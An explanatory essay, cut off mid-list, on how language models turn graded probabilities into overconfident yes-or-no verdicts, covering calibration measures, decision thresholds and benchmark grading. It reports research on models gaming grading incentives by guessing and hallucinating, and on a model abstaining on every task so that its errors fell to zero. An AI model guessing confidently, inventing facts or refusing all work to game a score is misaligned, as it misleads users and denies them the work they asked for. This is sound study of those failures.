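# How language models turn graded evidence into overconfident verdicts

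## Graded judgments, verdicts and how confidence is measured

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to answer questions, sift documents and recommend decisions. In much of this work, the evidence supports a conclusion only to some degree. A graded judgment expresses that degree as a probability or a score. A categorical verdict is an answer chosen from a short list of labels, such as yes or no.

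Suppose a model reads documents about a supplier, and together they make it 62% likely that the supplier will deliver on time. A buyer asks whether it will, and the model answers "yes". The answer is defensible, since on-time delivery is more likely than not, but the buyer cannot tell from that word alone whether the documents made it 62% or 99% likely.

The degree of confidence can be lost in four places. The model's internal state may never have represented anything like 62%, because its processing of the documents had already settled on yes. The internal state may have represented 62%, but the model then wrote "I am 95% sure". The answer format may accept only yes or no, which leaves no way to report 62%, whatever the model computed. Or the buyer may read "62% likely" and plan as though delivery were certain. It matters which of these happened, because a richer answer format will not help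 a model whose internal state is already lopsided, and better training will not stop a buyer from rounding up.

### How a probability becomes a word

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how a model produces each one. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score $u_i$, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

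$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

In their simplified example with a four-word vocabulary, the words "So long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities. A common variant first divides the logits by a number called the temperature. Values below 1 make the most probable token even more likely, so the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1.

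Now suppose the two candidates are "yes" at 0.62 and "no" at 0.38. Greedy decoding gives "yes" every time. Sampling gives "yes" in about 62 of 100 runs at temperature 1, and in more than 99 of 100 at temperature 0.1. Each run outputs only one word, "yes" or "no". The 0.62 is a token probability, the probability the model assigns to an answer token before the decoding rule chooses, and chatbot users normally don't see it.

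When a model writes "I am 62% sure", it generates the number the same way as any other text, so its stated confidence need not match the probability it assigns to the token "yes". In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a test of small open models, stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same items.

The size of such a gap depends heavily on the prompt used to measure the token probability, so a token probability means little unless the prompt is known. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Llama 3 to Qwen3.5. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer. The average probability of the answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of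 the 20 pairings of model and dataset, the change also reversed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, do not think the token probability of "yes" should be 62%. A model that imitates text will reproduce writers' choices about what to mention. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and earlier research found that language models lean towards describing bananas as green. A model that must predict an outcome has a different reason to depart from the odds. If a coin lands heads 62% of the time, always predicting heads is right 62% of the time, while predicting heads on a random 62% of tosses is right only $0.62^2 + 0.38^2$, or about 53%, of the time. Accuracy therefore favours putting all the probability on "heads", and Wagner and Abend call it a category error to treat this as a calibration failure.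 They would have the model report the probability as its answer.

Wagner and Abend are right about what accuracy rewards, but their argument doesn't help someone who has been treating the token probability as the chance of the event. They also concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too.

Training also changes what these numbers mean. Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains that model on instructions paired with suitable responses, and developers usually add a stage that rewards the responses people prefer. Researchers often call a model "instruction-tuned" when it has been through both stages. A reasoning model also writes out a reasoning trace before it answers.

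The model predicts its answer token from everything that precedes it, including its own reasoning trace. If the trace ends with "so the supplier will probably deliver", the answer will almost certainly be "yes", even though the documents still support delivery at only 62%. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports an extreme case from a toy experiment on a model that takes images as well as text. The model reasoned and answered over several turns with all its earlier work in view, and the probability of the answer rose almost to one after a single round. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b worked through mathematics problems, and its confidence in the final answer was mostly near either its level without reasoning or its level at the end. A sudden jump in confidence is not a fault on mathematics problems, because they have definite answers, but it would be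 on the supplier question.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies: of all the claims it rates at 70%, about 70% come true. In symbols, with $Y = 1$ when the claim is true and $p$ the stated probability,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid p = r) = r \quad \text{for every value } r \text{ the forecaster uses.}$$

The same definition covers a model's confidence in its own answers, with $Y = 1$ when the answer is correct. Overconfidence is then average confidence minus average accuracy, when the difference is positive.

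The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the frequency of true outcomes there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

The ECE formula takes absolute values, so a model that is overconfident on some items and underconfident on others can have a large ECE even when its average overconfidence is zero.

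A forecaster can be well calibrated without assessing individual cases. Suppose 70% of suppliers deliver on time, and a forecaster states 70% for every supplier without examining any of them. The forecaster's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but a buyer learns only the base rate, not which suppliers are more likely to be late. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives a similar example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

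What the forecaster lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones (psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity). The standard measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

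$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Perfect separation scores 1, and the forecaster who always states 70% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The score depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding ten points to each one doesn't change it.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token probabilities tend to distinguish correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence does. Kim and Kang's data suggest that this depends on the prompt. In their experiment, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token probability had 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer and 0.568 after a bare question.

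### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, with lower values better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Take an event with a true probability of 0.7. A forecaster who states 0.7 pays $0.3^2 = 0.09$ when the event happens and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ when it does not, which averages $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. A forecaster who states 1.0 pays nothing seven times in ten and a full 1 the other three times, an average of 0.30. In general, stating $s$ when the true probability is $p$ costs

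$$p(1-p) + (s-p)^2$$

on average. Only $s = p$ removes the last term, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule: a forecaster does best, in expectation, by reporting exactly what it believes. The term $p(1-p)$ remains however good the forecaster is.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score penalises a failure to tell cases apart. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two calibrated weather forecasters. One is certain and right every day, and has a Brier score of 0. The other gives a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains half the time, and has a score of 1/4.

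The algebra behind this appears step by step in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). Let $w_k$ be the share of forecasts that state $p_k$, let $q_k$ be the fraction of those that come true, and let $\bar{y}$ be the overall frequency. The average cost within one group is $q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2$, which equals $(p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

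$$\text{Brier} = R - S + U$$

Statisticians call $R = \sum_k w_k (q_k - p_k)^2$ the reliability, $S = \sum_k w_k (\bar{y} - q_k)^2$ the resolution and $U = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ the uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so smaller is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses that score as the benchmark and counts a forecast as useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

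All of these measures need only a confidence score and a mark of right or wrong for each item, which most benchmarks could supply, but developers seldom publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Rounding, polarization and flat confidence

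Complaints that a model is "overconfident" or "black and white" mix together different faults, which the measures above can separate. For example, five forecasters might rate the same large set of claims. The evidence makes half of the claims 62% likely to be true and the other half 38% likely, so half of all the claims are true.

| Forecaster | States for the weaker claims | States for the stronger claims | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
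|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.2356 |
| Rounds coarsely | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.2360 |
| Polarizes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.3445 |
| Always states the base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| Always states 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.4100 |

Coarse rounding does almost no harm here. Polarization, a shift towards the ends of the scale that the evidence does not justify, ruins the calibration but does not change the ranking, so someone with enough past outcomes could correct it by moving the numbers back towards the middle. No such correction exists for confidence that does not vary with correctness. A formula can bring the ECE to zero by turning a constant 0.9 into a constant 0.5, but it cannot recover which claims were stronger.

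Real models show each of these, often mixed. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. AUROC still ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so much of the ranking survived. But rounding cannot fully explain these responses, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" on 68% of items and was right on only 79% of those. Such clustering also leaves most of the ECE's bins sparse or empty, which makes the ECE estimate unreliable.

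*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) provides the clearest example of polarization. Models predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the token probabilities of the two multiple-choice answers served as the forecast. Base models gave scores bunched around 0.5, while instruction-tuned versions often gave scores near 0 or 1. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well (both had an AUROC of 0.86), but the base version was underconfident by 0.07 on average and the tuned version was overconfident by 0.22.

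Some recent small reasoning models show flat confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated confidences clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, which moved the model from the last row of the table towards the row above it.

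### Why the evidence stops at 62%

Even the forecaster in the table who follows the evidence exactly reaches an AUROC of only 0.62, and no forecaster with the same evidence could do better. The remaining uncertainty is called outcome uncertainty, and it exists because the available facts do not settle the outcome. It is different from uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge. For example, a model might put delivery at 62% because it missed a page in the file recording that the goods have already arrived.

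Much of the literature calls outcome uncertainty aleatoric and lack of knowledge epistemic. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the aleatoric kind with a fair coin, where no further context or training data would allow a better forecast than 50%. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could beat 50%, so the boundary between the two kinds depends on how one models the situation. The definition above refers to the available facts because fixing them also fixes the boundary.

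How confident a model should be depends on whether the available evidence settles the answer. Exam-style benchmarks have one correct answer per question, so a model that has learned the material should be nearly certain, and being nearly certain every time does little visible harm. On the census task, people with the same ten recorded characteristics have different incomes, so a model would be wrong to be nearly certain about everyone, however much it had learned. XGBoost, a standard statistical method that Cruz and colleagues trained on 1.5 million records, was almost perfectly calibrated on that task and still right only 82% of the time.

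Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend looking up more information when the model lacks knowledge, and abstaining when the uncertainty is in the question itself. Looking things up is sensible, but abstaining seems wrong for the supplier, since 62% is as complete an answer as the file allows and a buyer can use it to decide whether to order a reserve.

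## What a verdict discards, and the case for giving one

Whether a buyer should order a reserve depends on how likely the goods are to come late and on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that they come late, $B$ the money a reserve saves if they do, and $H$ the money it wastes if they don't. On average a reserve gains $pB$ and loses $(1-p)H$, so ordering one pays when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

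The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in 1975. In their version, $B$ is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and $H$ is the harm of treating one who does not have it. The physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+B/H)$, which is the same fraction rearranged.

The threshold can be far from 50%. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an undetected disease costs 95, a detected and treated one costs 15, an unneeded intervention costs 5, and leaving a healthy person alone costs 0. Intervening lowers the cost by 80 if the patient is sick and raises it by 5 if not, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. A patient with a 10% risk should get the intervention, although the verdict "not diseased" would be right for nine such patients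 in ten.

Suppose a delivery has a 30% chance of being late, and two buyers ask a model whether it will be. A reserve would save a shop €1,000 if the goods came late and waste €1,000 if they did not, so the shop's threshold for keeping one is 0.5. A reserve would save a hospital €9,000 or waste €1,000, so its threshold is 0.1. The model tells both buyers "no, it won't be late". That answer suits the shop, because a reserve would lose it €400 on average ($0.3 \times 1000 - 0.7 \times 1000$), but not the hospital, which would gain €2,000 on average from a reserve ($0.3 \times 9000 - 0.7 \times 1000$). Answering "yes" would suit the hospital but lead the shop to keep a reserve it shouldn't. The answer "30%" lets each buyer compare the chance with its own threshold.

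A verdict does no harm here if the model's input identifies who is making the decision. If the hospital states its costs, the model can compare 30% with 10% and answer "order the reserve". The hospital needs nothing more for that one decision.

### What a label leaves out

Buyers often need the probability later. Suppose a model labels two deliveries "not late", one with a 45% chance of being late and the other with a 5% chance. The buyer then learns that both shipments lack a customs form, a fault three times as common among late deliveries as among punctual ones. By Bayes' rule, this triples the odds of lateness, so 45% becomes 71% and 5% becomes 14%. A buyer who has only the labels can't tell which delivery is likely to be late.

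Verdicts also combine badly. If a repair needs three parts, each with an independent 70% chance of arriving on time, a model could truthfully call each one "likely on time", but the chance that all three arrive on time is $0.7^3$, or about 34%.

A reader may also have more than two options. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a diagnostic test, which produces two thresholds. Below a "testing" threshold the physician should withhold treatment, above a "test-treatment" threshold the physician should treat at once, and in between it is best to test. Suppose a test detects a share $s$ of sick patients, clears a share $c$ of healthy ones and costs $k$. Testing, and treating only the positives, beats doing nothing when

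$$p > \frac{(1-c)H + k}{sB + (1-c)H},$$

and it beats treating everyone when

$$p < \frac{cH - k}{cH + (1-s)B}.$$

With $B = 80$ and $H = 5$ as before, suppose a test is right 90% of the time both for patients who have the disease and for those who don't, and has a burden of 1. It is worth using when the probability of disease is between about 2% and 28%. The label "not diseased" could cover patients at 1%, 15% and 40%, but the first needs neither a test nor treatment, the second needs the test, and the third needs treatment without waiting for a test.

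### What coarse reporting costs

An adviser with many readers cannot work through each one's costs, but the Brier score gives a general price for a misreported probability. Reporting $r$ when the true probability is $p$ adds $(r-p)^2$ to the unavoidable $p(1-p)$, as expanding the expected score confirms:

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p - 2pr + r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2.$$

Rounding a calibrated probability to the nearest 5% moves it by at most 0.025 and adds at most $0.025^2 = 0.000625$ to its expected Brier score. Rounding 0.7 up to 1 adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$, which is 144 times as much.

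The same formula prices coarser reports. The averages below assume that every value of $p$ is equally common.

| How the probability reaches the reader | Largest added loss | Average added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to the nearest 5% | 0.000625 | 0.0002 |
| Rounded to the nearest 10% | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| Five equal bands, read at their midpoints | 0.01 | 0.0033 |
| Yes or no, read as 75% or 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0208 |
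| Yes or no, read as certain | 0.25 | 0.0833 |

Reporting the evidence in five bands loses little information. Even with a bare "yes", the loss is four times as large when the reader takes it for certainty as when the reader takes it to mean "somewhere above half". On these assumptions, when a yes-or-no answer is taken for certainty, three quarters of the loss comes from polarization and one quarter from discretization.

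There is a direct link between this squared penalty and the two buyers. Measure each reader's stakes so that $B + H = 1$. The threshold $t$ then equals $H$, and acting gains $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$ on average. If the adviser reports $r$ instead of $p$, the only readers who choose wrongly are those whose thresholds lie between $p$ and $r$, and each of them loses the distance from $p$ to $t$. For thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss is

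$$\int_p^r (t-p)\,dt = \frac{(r-p)^2}{2}.$$

So a rounding error does little total harm, because it misleads few readers and harms each of them only slightly. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes the decision of at most 2.5% of these readers, while reporting a probability of 0.7 as certain changes it for 30%.

Real thresholds are spread unevenly, though, and many medical and safety decisions have thresholds of a few per cent. In that range, a small rounding step can matter more than a large distortion elsewhere. With the 6% threshold above, a physician told 5% when the risk is 7% would wrongly withhold the intervention, but one told 100% when the risk is 70% would intervene either way. Rounding 2% down to 0% is worse still, because it presents a possible event as impossible. An adviser who rounds should use finer steps near 0% and 100% than in the middle.

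### Who should draw the line

Philosophers of science argued about this long before language models existed. In 1953, Richard Rudner started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner observed that we would demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He concluded that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. In the terms used here, each acceptance has a threshold that depends on $B$ and $H$.

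Richard Jeffrey rejected the premise in 1956. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities and that the people who act on them should supply the values. As in the problem of the shop and the hospital, his reason was that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. A batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard for accepting "this batch is safe" suits both uses.

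Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.3 has accepted a second hypothesis, that the probability is 0.3, and must have judged the evidence for this second hypothesis strong enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. A buyer who thinks lateness is 30% likely need not be certain that 30% is the correct figure.

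Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's case, but revives its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Steele argues that an adviser may privately hold any degree of belief, but must report it in a form others can use, which is often coarser than the belief itself. Climate assessments, for example, reserve "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%. An adviser whose estimate wavers between 60% and 70% has to choose between that word and a weaker one, and it is hard to see how to do so without asking which error would do more damage.

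I think Steele is right that values remain, but the calculations above suggest that how much influence they give an adviser depends on the size of the steps between possible answers. Choosing between 65% and 70% can affect only readers whose thresholds lie in that interval. Choosing between "yes" and "no" for a probability near one half can mislead up to half of readers if their thresholds are evenly spread. Jeffrey's advice therefore still achieves most of what he wanted, even if it does not make the adviser neutral.

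There are also ways to do this without probabilities. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* describes advisers who give a range of estimates, make a conclusion conditional on a stated assumption, or report test results at several significance levels. A conditional conclusion suits the supplier question well, because a buyer who reads "on time, assuming that the customs form arrives by Friday" knows what to check.

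### The defense of yes-or-no claims

In *The epistemic and pragmatic function of dichotomous claims*, Uygun Tunç, Tunç and Lakens (2023) defend the practice of computing a continuous statistic, such as a p-value, but reporting only whether the hypothesis was rejected. Many statisticians condemn this practice.

The procedure comes from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who treated a test as a rule for acting. Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes $\alpha$, the rate at which the rule will reject true hypotheses, and designs the study to limit $\beta$, the rate at which it will miss real effects. The researcher then follows the rule. These rates describe how often the rule errs over many uses, not the probability that a particular rejection is correct. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects, of which 100 are real, with $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 20\%$. They will detect 80 real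 effects and announce 45 false ones, so 36% of their announcements will be wrong even though the rule worked as designed.

Uygun Tunç and colleagues argue that such a rule gives science statements that can count against a theory. No particular value of a continuous statistic contradicts a theory that predicts a difference between two groups. A rule fixed in advance converts that value into a tentatively accepted fact, "there was no difference of the predicted size", which can contradict the theory. They also give the practical reason that other researchers can dispute a definite claim more easily than a hedged one.

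Lakens has since found support in the statistician John Tukey. Tukey observed that scientists can no longer gather in one room to agree on decisions, as members of the early Royal Society sometimes could, so they need conclusions they can share with one another. He wrote that replacing conclusions as the basic means of communication would require people to "rearrange and replan the entire fabric of science".

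These are good reasons for a research community to make categorical claims, but they apply less well to an adviser whose readers include a shop and a hospital. Fixing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ sets a balance between the two errors, and no single balance can suit both buyers. Neyman and Pearson left that balance to the investigator, which is reasonable when investigators bear the consequences of their own mistakes but less reasonable when someone else does.

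The scientific verdict also has protections that a chatbot's "yes" usually lacks. The researcher states the rule before seeing the data, readers know what it is, and the article normally prints the statistic next to the verdict, so a reader with different costs can apply a stricter or looser standard. Nobody knows what probability a chatbot requires before it writes "yes", and it may require different probabilities on different days. (How models handle p-values near the conventional cutoff is a matter for the experiments on evidence strength.)

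The argument about criticism is stronger for single claims than for collections. If a forecaster says one delivery is 62% likely to be on time, neither outcome can prove the forecast wrong. But a forecaster who says this about a thousand deliveries was wrong if only 45% of them arrive on time. A buyer who consults a model once cannot run that test, but a developer or an evaluator can, and they are better placed to criticize the model anyway.

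The defense suggests a better answer to the supplier question than a bare number: "Probably on time, about 62%; order a reserve if a delay would cost you more than about 1.6 times what the reserve would." This commits the model to a claim and leaves the choice to the buyer. The 1.6 comes from the threshold formula. With $p = 0.38$, ordering pays when $B/H$ exceeds $0.62/0.38$, or about 1.63. Here $B$ is the saving after paying for the reserve, which the model's answer would also need to specify.

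### How grading rewards guessing

So far the adviser has been free to choose between a verdict and a probability. Language models learn partly from scores, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scores push models towards verdicts. They study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

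Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has barely seen. The researchers prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

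Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", depending on how answers are graded. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including an admission of ignorance. An answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $q$, while abstaining scores 0. Some answer always has a chance above zero, so abstaining is never the best response. This is true whatever the model believes, however it works, and whether or not it can search the web.

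Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both can answer 60 correctly and can only guess at the other 40. One leaves the 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of them right by luck, and scores 70, so it ranks higher even though it gave 30 wrong answers. The same grading doesn't reward a model for writing "62% likely" instead of "yes", since a hedged answer can earn at most the same point.

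Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to see how common such grading is. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Nine of the ten used right-or-wrong grading as their main measure and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where another language model rates responses on a ten-point scale. Its instructions still imply that an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors might get 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error but ranks models by accuracy.

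*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds four older tests to the list, MMLU (knowledge), HellaSwag (common sense), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (arithmetic), and finds that none of them rewards abstaining. It also separates two ways a benchmark can affect a model. Developers may use its questions and grading directly in training, or they may use its scores to choose which finished model to release. A change to the public leaderboard would be more certain to affect which model they release than how they train models privately.

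### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $q$ of being right should answer when

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q > t.$$

This reverses Pauker and Kassirer's rule. They calculate the threshold from a benefit and a harm, whereas the grader chooses the threshold, fixes the benefit at 1 point and calculates the harm. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 0.9 gives 9. In the 100-question example, a target of 0.75 leaves the cautious model at 60 points and lowers the guesser to $70 - 30 \times 3 = -20$.

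The proposal differs in two ways from older tests that also deducted points. First, the grader tells the model the target, so one model can in principle be best at every target, whereas a hidden penalty would favor whichever developer guessed it correctly. Second, Kalai and colleagues want the targets added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a new test of honesty would have little influence beside nine that reward guessing.

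However, "I don't know" is also a categorical verdict, and sometimes a poor one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short companion to the paper, points out that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. On the supplier question, a model that puts the chance of on-time delivery at 62% would answer "yes" at a confidence target of 0.5 and "I don't know" at 0.75, and neither answer includes the 62%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are a false trichotomy, but they consider it better than a false dichotomy.

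Repeating the question at many targets recovers the missing number, because the model should switch from answering to abstaining at 0.62. A small change to the rewards makes this exact. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, consider multiplying every reward by $1-t$, which leaves each decision unchanged and makes the expected reward of answering $q - t$. Suppose a model answers at every target up to $r$ and abstains above it. Averaged over evenly spread targets, it earns

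$$\int_0^r (q-t)\,dt = qr - \frac{r^2}{2},$$

which is greatest at $r = q$. The grader has in effect scored the model's confidence with a proper scoring rule, without asking for a number.

### Whether models respond to the stakes

Kalai and colleagues prove what the best response to a grading rule is, but they do not show by experiment how much of the guessing comes from the rule. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026), which otherwise builds on their work, points out that they name two possible reasons a model invents an answer without separating them: it cannot retrieve the fact, or training rewarded it for not abstaining. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, so a difference in its behavior should reflect something other than ability.

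Incentives may not be the whole problem, because models in one study rarely abstained even when told the penalty for an error. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which newer models have since replaced. They offered "I don't know" as an option, set the penalty for an error at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and asked the models to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. At that penalty, a model that always answers and is right 90% of the time loses about 9 points per question.

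In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) got a very different result from GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models, none of which is still current. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. When a prompt urged caution and added an option to abstain, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly where its token probabilities had been low. In another experiment, they told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, and the models abstained more often as the threshold rose from 0% to 100%.

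The wording of the task may explain part of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold or a plain warning, while Mohamadi and colleagues gave a penalty that the models had to convert into a threshold. Wording also mattered within the Kumaran experiment. Gemma hardly reacted to the first version of the threshold instruction, and the researchers chose a better one from 20 paraphrases. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. So some models can apply a threshold, but users can't assume that a model will.

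Abstaining also lost correct answers. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o answered 637 of the 1,000 questions correctly and 363 wrongly. With it, the model answered 300 correctly and 134 wrongly. It gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For anyone with a decision threshold below 60%, the warning made GPT-4o less useful.

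Changing the rewards used in training has stronger effects than prompting, and these effects support the incentive argument. In *KARL* (2026), right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy on factual questions but eliminated abstention. When the rewards were fixed at +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, the models instead drifted towards abstaining on everything. This kind of training compares several responses to the same question, and many of the comparisons contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining often scored highest.

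An even smaller reward for abstaining can have the same effect. In one run reported in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a programming model earned 1 point for code that passed the tests, 0 for code that failed and 0.1 for abstaining. With those rewards, it should have attempted any task on which it had more than a 10% chance of passing, but it abstained on all 400 tasks of a programming benchmark. Its error rate fell to zero, which would look like success to anyone who measured only errors.

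Kalai and colleagues propose something harder, a single model that adjusts to whatever target the user states. Wu and colleagues had tried this earlier, but error rates barely changed with the target. He and colleagues traced the failure to the training algorithm, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of three right responses and one wrong one, the wrong response gets an adjusted score of −1.73 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, because the division cancels the larger penalty. The target still has some effect on the scores only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such groups were rare.

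He and colleagues removed the division and trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, scaling the penalties down gradually so that the highest targets did not dominate. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

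## Experiments that vary the strength of the evidence

If a new email raises the chance that a supplier will deliver on time from 62% to 63%, a model's assessment of the supplier should barely change. Researchers can test whether it does without looking inside the model, by changing only one number or document in the prompt and comparing the answers.

### The jump at p = 0.05

The most direct test uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists, so a smaller value is stronger evidence. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. Critics use "dichotomania" to mean treating results on the two sides of that threshold as different in kind.

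McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, looked for this habit in twelve versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They used three multiple-choice questions:

- **Description.** Cancer patients who wrote daily about their blessings lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and patients who wrote about other people's misfortunes lived 7.5. Did the first group live longer, less long or equally long, or "cannot it be determined"?
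- **Prediction.** In a trial, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. Is a new patient from the same population more likely to recover on A, less likely or equally likely, or can nobody tell?
- **Decision.** Given the same trial, should physicians prescribe A or B, or is there no difference?

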